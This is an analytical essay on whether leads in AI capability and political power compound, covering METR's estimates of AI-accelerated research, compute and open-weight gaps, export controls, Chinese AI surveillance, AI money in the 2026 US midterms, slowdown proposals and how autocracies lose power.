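A company with the best AI can use it to design, program and test its next model. It can also sell access to its current model and spend the revenue on chips. If thousands of programmers use its coding assistant and correct the mistakes, the company learns where the model fails, while a rival with few customers has to pay people to test for failures.

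Followers get some of the same benefits. They can rent the leader's model for their own research, and investors may pay for their chips long before they have much revenue. A lead grows if the leader gains more from being ahead than followers gain from having someone to follow. In the earlier model of a leader and a follower, this was the comparison between *c* and *d*.

So far, accelerating revenue growth in AI has not protected the early leader. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year, while that of Anthropic, which started later, grew tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company could start with a tenth of its rival's revenue and catch up in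 a little over two years.

### When a lead widens

Suppose a developer's capability *x* grows at the rate *x*^*p*, where the exponent *p* measures how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. A leader starts with a capability of 1.2 and a follower with 1, and neither copies the other.

| *p* | Leader at time 0.8 | Follower at time 0.8 | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Follower's delay |
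|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |

Measured as a ratio, the lead shrinks when *p* is below 1, stays the same when *p* is 1, and grows when *p* is above 1, that is, when doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress. With *p* at 2, the leader's capability would become infinite shortly after time 0.8. Some limit would have to slow it down before that, but the lead might already be enormous by the time that limit took effect.

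The last column gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's starting point. This delay stays constant because the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, but later. A follower can therefore stay exactly two months behind while the ratio of its capability to the leader's falls sharply.

The same arithmetic applies to whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country would produce a quarter of world output if all countries were equally advanced, and the others follow its path three years late. If output grows by 3% a year, the leader's share is about 27%. At 30% a year it is 42%, and if output doubles every year it is 73%. The leader could outgrow the others this way without conquering them or slowing them down, but the delay would have to stay at three years while growth became extremely fast, and the leader would have to keep buying whatever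 it could not make itself. The United States, for example, leads in AI but still depends on chips made in Taiwan.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence on *p* comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

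METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, rather than 2 times. This is a large effect for technology that could barely do an hour's programming in early 2025. METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

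METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the finding, which weakens it as public evidence. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic believes rivals could catch up faster if they knew what it knows.

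A leading AI developer that speeds up may not be widening its lead, because its rivals may have sped up too. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated that progress had accelerated to 1.4 times the earlier rate, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic on a similar index. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation implies that Anthropic has pulled further ahead of its competitors.

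Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asks whether AI progress could accelerate even with a fixed supply of chips, a scenario many writers call a software intelligence explosion. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

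The effects of these links multiply. Suppose that doubling capability quadruples research labour. Experiments also need chips, so quadrupling labour might only double total effort. If later discoveries are harder, doubling effort might make progress 1.87 times as fast. That is less than double, so *p* is about 0.9 and a proportional lead shrinks. But if quadrupling labour multiplied effort by 2.3 instead of 2, *p* would be about 1.1 and the lead would widen. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest change in one link can reverse the result.

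Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He also thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out the most extreme view about chips, that extra labour would hardly help unless computing power grew just as fast. It does not rule out a later shortage of chips for experiments. He concludes that the evidence "still could go either way" on whether progress would keep accelerating. Even if progress did not keep accelerating, he expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times faster.

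Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious than Davidson. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson's position seems better supported by the public evidence, because a doubling of speed shows that the feedback loop works but not that each round of improvement will add more than the last.

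### What time horizons measure

METR also tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks mostly involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR's original data, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019.

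METR's time horizon trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear how much improvement a doubling represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that the difficulty of tasks for AI hardly changes between those that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability has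 units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If he is right, nobody can read *p* off a graph.

Horizons may also exaggerate how much AI helps with real research, which has many tasks that can't be marked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its researchers considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

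Naam's comparison is a good reason not to infer from a 27-hour horizon that AI can run a research project for 27 hours. It is a weaker reason to doubt METR's finding about Anthropic, because AI could double the speed of research by doing thousands of short tasks. But if humans still have to choose what to research, their judgement will become the bottleneck, and *p* will fall as AI takes over everything else.

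### Who has the computing power

A lead in chips is easier to measure than a lead in ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used customs records to estimate where AI chips go. It estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Those shares could change quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, one year's new chips provide about one and a half times as much computing power as all earlier chips combined. A follower that could buy most of next year's chips would have more computing power than today's leader within a year. A lead in computing power therefore lasts only if the leader can keep outbidding rivals or keep them out of the market.

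The American lead in computing power has also brought a smaller advantage in capability than one might expect. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. This may be partly because American companies use most of their chips to serve customers, or because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Still, the comparison suggests either that extra computing power brings diminishing returns or that followers can make up for having less by copying.

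The order of the leading American AI companies keeps changing. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top two than any Gemini model had been since February. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above Astra. Competition this close suggests that no company has a runaway lead, at least among publicly available models.

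### How quickly followers catch up

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one is therefore a rough measure of how long only a few companies control a capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day on which a public closed model matched the open-weight model's score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A single measurement can mislead because the gap grows daily and then drops suddenly with each major open-weight release.

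Other releases in Raschka's comparison lagged by between 71 days, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 175 days, for Amazon's Ergo. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a related index and finds that the gap peaked at about 10 months in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months, which looks like rapid catch-up.

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. Some of the apparent catch-up may therefore reflect training aimed at well-known tests.

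The gap also seems to be larger in cybersecurity, which matters more for political power than most subjects. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The two estimates use different tests, so the difference between them does not show that the gap has started growing again.

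Across all subjects, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months and 8 points on its index, up from its earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. The increases are small, so followers seem to have kept up with a leader that was improving faster than before.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's access to such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a company uses a model in its own research for three months before selling it, an open-weight model three months behind the public version is six months behind the company's internal use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the recent acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

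Rivals can use a leading company's best model to speed up their own research as long as the company sells it. If the company kept the model to itself, only it would get the speed-up, which could weaken one of the main checks on its lead. It would also give up revenue. That would be a serious sacrifice in the present market, but it might be worthwhile if the model could do most AI research without people.

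### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower might ask the leader's model a million difficult questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. The follower's model can then learn methods that took the leader a lot of work to find.

In September 2026 The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

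Neither side supports its claim with a measurement, and each has reasons to prefer its own version. The US government could slow China down by policing access to American models if distillation were the main cause, while Chinese companies would deserve more of the credit if it were a minor one.

Benchmark scores give some support to the second view. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, Artificial Analysis scored it 55. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was above GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Copying a model does not normally produce a better one, though Moonshot could have learned from several models at once or prepared especially well for this kind of test.

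If leading companies kept their best models private for longer, it would be a clearer test of whether distillation explains most of followers' catch-up, because followers cannot distil a model they cannot query. If it does, the gap should widen quickly. If the gap stays the same, followers must be finding most of the improvements themselves, hiring people who know them, or reading published research.

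### Why three months can be worth more than it used to be

If the leader and its followers all double their speed, a gap of three months contains as much progress as six months did before. Time horizons roughly show the size of this effect. When horizons doubled every seven months, a model three months ahead had a horizon about 1.35 times as long as its follower's. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it is about 1.78 times as long, so a follower could do 15-hour tasks when the leader could do 27-hour ones.

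If horizons in cybersecurity followed the same trend, which is uncertain, a lag of six and a half months would give the leader a horizon 3.5 times as long as the follower's. So a gap that stays the same in months does not refute the claim that leads are growing unless the speed of progress has also stayed the same, and the evidence from METR suggests it has not.

A larger gap in capability may not bring more power if the returns to a better model have levelled off. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A group with this model could attack many of the same computers as a group with a better one. Unless the leader's defences improved just as quickly, the follower would be able to cause real trouble, however large the lead.

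How long a lead has to last depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Three months might be enough to find and exploit flaws in rivals' networks, but it would not be enough to build a robot army. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own weapons. The danger is greatest if the leader can use a short lead to slow its followers down, because the lead then gets longer as well as larger in capability.

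### How governments try to change the catch-up rate

Governments already try to slow followers down. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In the two-actor model, these restrictions lower *d*, because a follower that cannot buy chips has to make them, smuggle them or rent them abroad.

The restrictions probably help explain why China has received only about a tenth of new computing power, although American companies would have bought a large share anyway. Chinese companies seem to be short of chips. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscribers three days after it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not meet demand. But it also planned to publish the model's weights, which would let companies with more chips run it for their own customers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy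 is changing the race*, suggests that Moonshot could benefit from other companies' computing power this way.

The restrictions have not visibly widened the gap between the best models. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were closer to the frontier on public measures in 2026 than at the end of 2024. The restrictions may still have had an effect, since the gap might have closed completely without them. They may also have limited how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many research agents they can run more than they limited the quality of those companies' best models. If AI soon does most AI research, a shortage of chips for running agents could become a much bigger handicap.

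The policy is hard to judge because nobody outside China knows how much computing power the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its chips without better information about who buys and rents them. It recommends requiring sellers to identify their customers.

China is also vulnerable to disruptions that no government planned. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a study of the chip trade, which estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A war over Taiwan could therefore increase the American lead even while damaging both countries.

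AsiaOne reported that China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. They would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover running a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. The rules are still a draft, so there is no evidence yet of how they affect the gap.

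If the final rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, they would mainly hurt people outside both countries' leading companies. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the frontier in early December, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Universities, small companies and governments that rely on open models could then be about twice as far behind, even if the leader's progress did not speed up.

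## How far AI and political power already strengthen each other

A feedback loop can form inside one country even when AI developers compete closely. A government can police its citizens with AI well behind the frontier, and its payments can help its suppliers build better AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) looks for such a loop in China by examining whether facial recognition helps the state control unrest and whether the state's purchases make Chinese AI companies more productive.

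### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues combined three kinds of records. They identified 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. A finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts showed when police and other security agencies had bought facial recognition. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Chinese companies also have to register new software and major upgrades, so the researchers could count the software that each of 7,837 facial recognition companies produced.

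Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, its agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

This does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a booming city might have both more protests and more money for police technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather as a source of random variation in unrest. Suppose people are protesting across China on a day when a thunderstorm keeps everyone indoors in one city but not in another. The storm has nothing to do with either city's police budget, so if the dry city then buys more facial recognition, its protest is the likely reason. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose which combinations of 18 weather measurements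 best predicted unrest. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was nearly twice as large with this method as in the simple comparison.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. So the researchers compared how much unrest rose across prefectures in weather that usually encourages it. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, the rise was about a quarter smaller. Where agencies had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the rise was about half as large. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks, so the difference probably wasn't just due to some cities being richer or more modern.

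This half of the evidence is weaker than the first. The result in its simplest form narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although it passes once the researchers control for population. Also, the amount of facial recognition a city owns doesn't vary by chance as the weather does, and a city that buys a lot of it may also be doing other things to prevent protests.

One possibility is that it employs more people to watch its residents. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes neighbourhood agents who visit people the authorities consider risky and try to settle complaints early. Many neighbourhoods give agents a monthly score out of ten and deduct two to five points if a complaint turns into collective action. Guo found that more agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while more cameras did not. Beraja and colleagues checked that police hiring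 did not explain their result, but that check could have missed these agents because they are not formal government employees.

Newer work by a second research team, using different data, supports the main finding. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in Chinese cities and compared the results with data on 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone were associated with fewer protests only within about 200 metres and made no reliable difference to a city's total. These associations don't establish causation.

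### What the contracts did for the companies

To study the other half of the loop, Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first security contract in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above average. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

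A police contract may give a company access to vast numbers of faces on which to train its software, as well as money. That training can improve products for shops as well as for police. To separate this effect from the general benefits of working for the government, the researchers compared police suppliers with companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers produced between 4 and 10 more products, depending on the method, though in one version of the analysis the difference could have been due to chance.

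Police suppliers also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but that finding is based on very few companies, since only 1% of these suppliers exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The software counts are limited too, because a registered product may be minor. However, Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial recognition accuracy.

Both halves of the loop therefore seem to exist, but the study measured each link only once, so it does not show whether each round brings larger gains than the last. The loop may even slow down, because police bought facial recognition after unrest, and a city where it prevented unrest would have less reason to buy more. The companies also gained no obvious power over the state. They got data and money, while the Communist Party kept control of both the police and the courts.

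### How much this says about AI today

Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability yet rests mainly on AI, and they do not think its progress in AI comes mainly from repression. They studied the technology of the 2010s, which could recognise a face but could not read someone's messages and summarise their opinions. They also did not study nationwide unrest. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid restrictions, and on 7 December the government relaxed most of the rules. A decade of buying facial recognition had not prevented the protests, though they may not have been the only reason for the change, since the economy was also suffering.

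Newer systems might also predict unrest. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes recent Chinese patents for AI that would do this. The Fujian Police Academy's system would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect crowds as they form. A law university in Chongqing designed a system to assess people who bring complaints to government offices. It would rate them as high risk if, for example, they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month or had been without steady work for over a year. The patents are evidence of what institutions want to build, but outsiders don't know how many of these systems the police use.

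*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that using AI to predict who threatens a government will always disappoint the rulers who rely on it, because real opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are serious threats, and is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 people who pose no serious threat. The police must then either ignore most of the alarms or harass thousands of innocent people. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the real opponents.

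Citizens also adapt, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials adjust figures to please their superiors. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can only move the problem, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

This argument about false alarms goes too far. If an equally accurate second system checked every alarm and made unrelated mistakes, only about 100 innocent people would still be flagged, and a third such system would reduce that to about one. In practice the systems would share many of their mistakes because they would learn from the same data, but better AI would raise fewer false alarms. A ruler with cheap AI could also investigate 10,000 people without arresting them. The argument is strongest for present systems, and for rulers who still need the goodwill of the people they wrongly accuse. Anastasopoulos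 and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people the state already suspects, and facial recognition seems to have done this in Chinese cities.

The loop may also spread abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI after unrest. But *The Sentinel State* (The Diplomat, 2024) argues that buyers do not get the party organisation that makes China's system formidable.

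### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, AI companies and their investors have tried to gain political power by funding super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

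Four people gave almost all of Leading the Future's money. NOTUS reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million of the $50.3 million it raised in 2025. Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it raised exactly $25 million between January and March 2026. The newsletter Citation Needed's spending tracker lists another $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz in February, which accounts for the whole sum.

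Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised over $140 million. Citation Needed could trace only $80.8 million. Part of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliate that does not have to name its donors.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Much of that money went into a fight between two networks, Public First and Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that the two spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York City who had helped write New York's AI safety law. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future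 spent opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was a defeat for the case for light regulation as well.

The November results were worse for the industry. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". By late October, the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

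A network can claim an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks took as their model, claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Campaign spending can influence legislators even when it fails to win elections. A senator who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague may quietly drop a bill, and nobody would count that as a victory for the industry. White thinks much of Fairshake's influence in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that its losses have reduced it. AI companies could also gain power without winning any elections, as the fictional Apex AI did by supplying data, advice and tax revenue. The midterms don't test that possibility,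 but they do show that AI money cannot yet reliably overcome voters who dislike what it is paying for.

### Who commands whom

The US government can influence AI companies more directly than they can influence it. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In an October 2026 analysis, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

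In June, the companies obeyed the government's orders. The government needed a law, officials to apply it and a company that would comply. It did not need better AI, so the episode is evidence of political power over AI, but not yet of a feedback loop between the two.

Early access could start a feedback loop if the government used the models to increase its own power. The advantage would be small at first, because at the speed METR measured, a month of progress makes time horizons only about a fifth longer. Early access would matter more if the government could also stop everyone else from getting the models.

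A president could also use control over releases selectively, delaying the models of a company whose executives had criticised him and approving those of a friendlier rival, which would gain customers while the first company waited. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason for the delay. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

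The balance of power could shift if the government came to depend on the models. In the summer of 2026, the government was able to order two of them offline for 19 days without losing its ability to collect taxes or pay soldiers. If agencies ran that work on one company's AI, the company would know that the same order would also shut down parts of the government.

### Public opinion

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centres contributed to Democratic victories. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

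Those votes slow the loop by making computing power harder to build, but they might also protect the companies that are already ahead. If local opposition stopped most new data centres, newcomers could not catch up by buying the latest chips, and the companies that already had data centres could charge customers more to use them. Voters who wanted to weaken those companies would do better to tax existing data centres or require their owners to rent space to competitors.

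### Proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If such tools worked, they would weaken the leading developers' main source of feedback, which is using their own AI to build the next version. Followers could still copy and buy what the leading developers had, so leads would tend to shrink. Employees also have some leverage because their companies still need them, but they will have less if AI takes over more of the research.

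In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation for the most advanced developers. The parts of his plan would affect those companies differently.

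| Proposal | Likely effect on the leading companies |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing | Protects them somewhat, because they can afford the cost more easily than a newcomer |
| Evaluators working inside the companies | Weakens them, because it becomes harder to hide misuse of their best models |
| Government power to block risky training | Weakens them, but gives more power to whoever runs the government |
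| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Weakens them if followers do not have to wait, and otherwise leaves their order much the same |

Testing is a heavier burden on smaller companies because much of its cost does not depend on a company's size. If testing cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% at one with revenue of $500 million. Amodei's plan would reduce this problem by covering only the most advanced developers, but a small company would still have to pay as soon as it caught up with them.

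The waiting period would be much harder on the leading companies. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the gap between the best public closed models and the best open-weight one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American law would not bind Kimi's maker, Moonshot, which could use the time to catch up if it didn't need new American models to learn from. Followers would gain less if American companies could withhold their stronger models from the public during the wait.

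Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable when the heads of the largest companies ask for regulation, and the testing requirements could discourage newcomers. But it doesn't fit the waiting period well, and it is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. If strict rules clearly protected the leading companies, their executives would probably agree on wanting them.

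Sacks is not neutral either, because the administration he advises already decides informally which models companies may release, and a law with published standards could limit its discretion. Amodei's plan might therefore restrain the government as well as the companies, but only if the power to block training came with clear criteria and a right to appeal in court. Without these, the law would make the current informal control permanent.

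### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow AI development by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and customers who pay for the best available AI could be worse off if rivals agree to improve it more slowly.

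This suit would not break up any of the four companies, though antitrust law is usually used to reduce a dominant company's power. If the subscribers won, the companies would have to keep racing against each other, which would make it harder for them to divide the market or to slow down together. An exemption would make both easier. If the four companies were allowed to discuss the pace of AI development, they might use that permission to prevent accidents or to protect themselves from a new competitor.

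Amodei had asked the government for an antitrust waiver covering only safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most who replied opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems safer because regulators could let companies share test results and still forbid them from agreeing on release dates.

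A slowdown required by law would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal. The new Democratic Congress would have to pass the law, and would then need either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The president's adviser has already condemned the plan.

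## How entrenched rulers, empires and monopolies have lost power

The typical dictatorship since 1946 has lasted only about 14 years, even though most dictators face neither free elections nor independent courts. Voters, courts and competitors still limit what American AI companies can do.

That figure comes from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The paper defines a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and influences policy. A regime ends when it loses a competitive election and lets the winner take office, when another group removes it by force, or when its own leaders rewrite those rules. Replacing one ruler with another from the same group does not end the regime. Egypt's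 military regime, for example, survived Hosni Mubarak's resignation in 2011 and ended only when its candidate lost the 2012 election.

*How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the same researchers, reports how these regimes ended. Coups ended 35% of them, elections 26%, popular uprisings 17% and armed insurgencies 8%. In another 8%, insiders changed the basic rules. Foreign powers ended only 4%, and in the remaining 2% the state broke up, joined another state or lost control of most of its territory.

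Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) lists 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than a natural death, an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. The cause is clear for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205 of those, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

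Svolik's 68% is much higher than the 35% for coups partly because insiders often remove a ruler but keep the regime. Svolik counts cases where one general replaces another from the same junta, but Geddes and her co-authors don't, because the regime survives. They found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy.

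Both sets of figures sort events by who directly caused them, which can hide how much those people depended on others. In December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest turned on Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and protests spread across the country. Svolik uses this as his example of a ruler who lost to the masses, but the crowds won because the army stopped using force against them.

### How rulers become safe from their own allies

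Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them if they take too much power, from established autocrats, who have already taken so much that the threat is no longer credible. Few dictators become established, but for those who do, each gain in power makes the next one easier. Their allies hesitate to rebel over a small power grab because the rebellion might fail, as about half of all coups do. If the allies let it pass, they are weaker when the next one comes.

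Some dictators create their own armed force and recruit it from their ethnic group, party or home region. *How Dictatorships Work* found that each year, almost 10% of dictators with such a force began to interfere in the regular army's promotions, compared with just over 5% of those without one. A loyal force makes a coup more likely to fail, so the dictator can risk offending army officers by promoting those loyal to him. The book concludes that once a dictator personally controls the security services, his inner circle can rarely take that control away in his lifetime.

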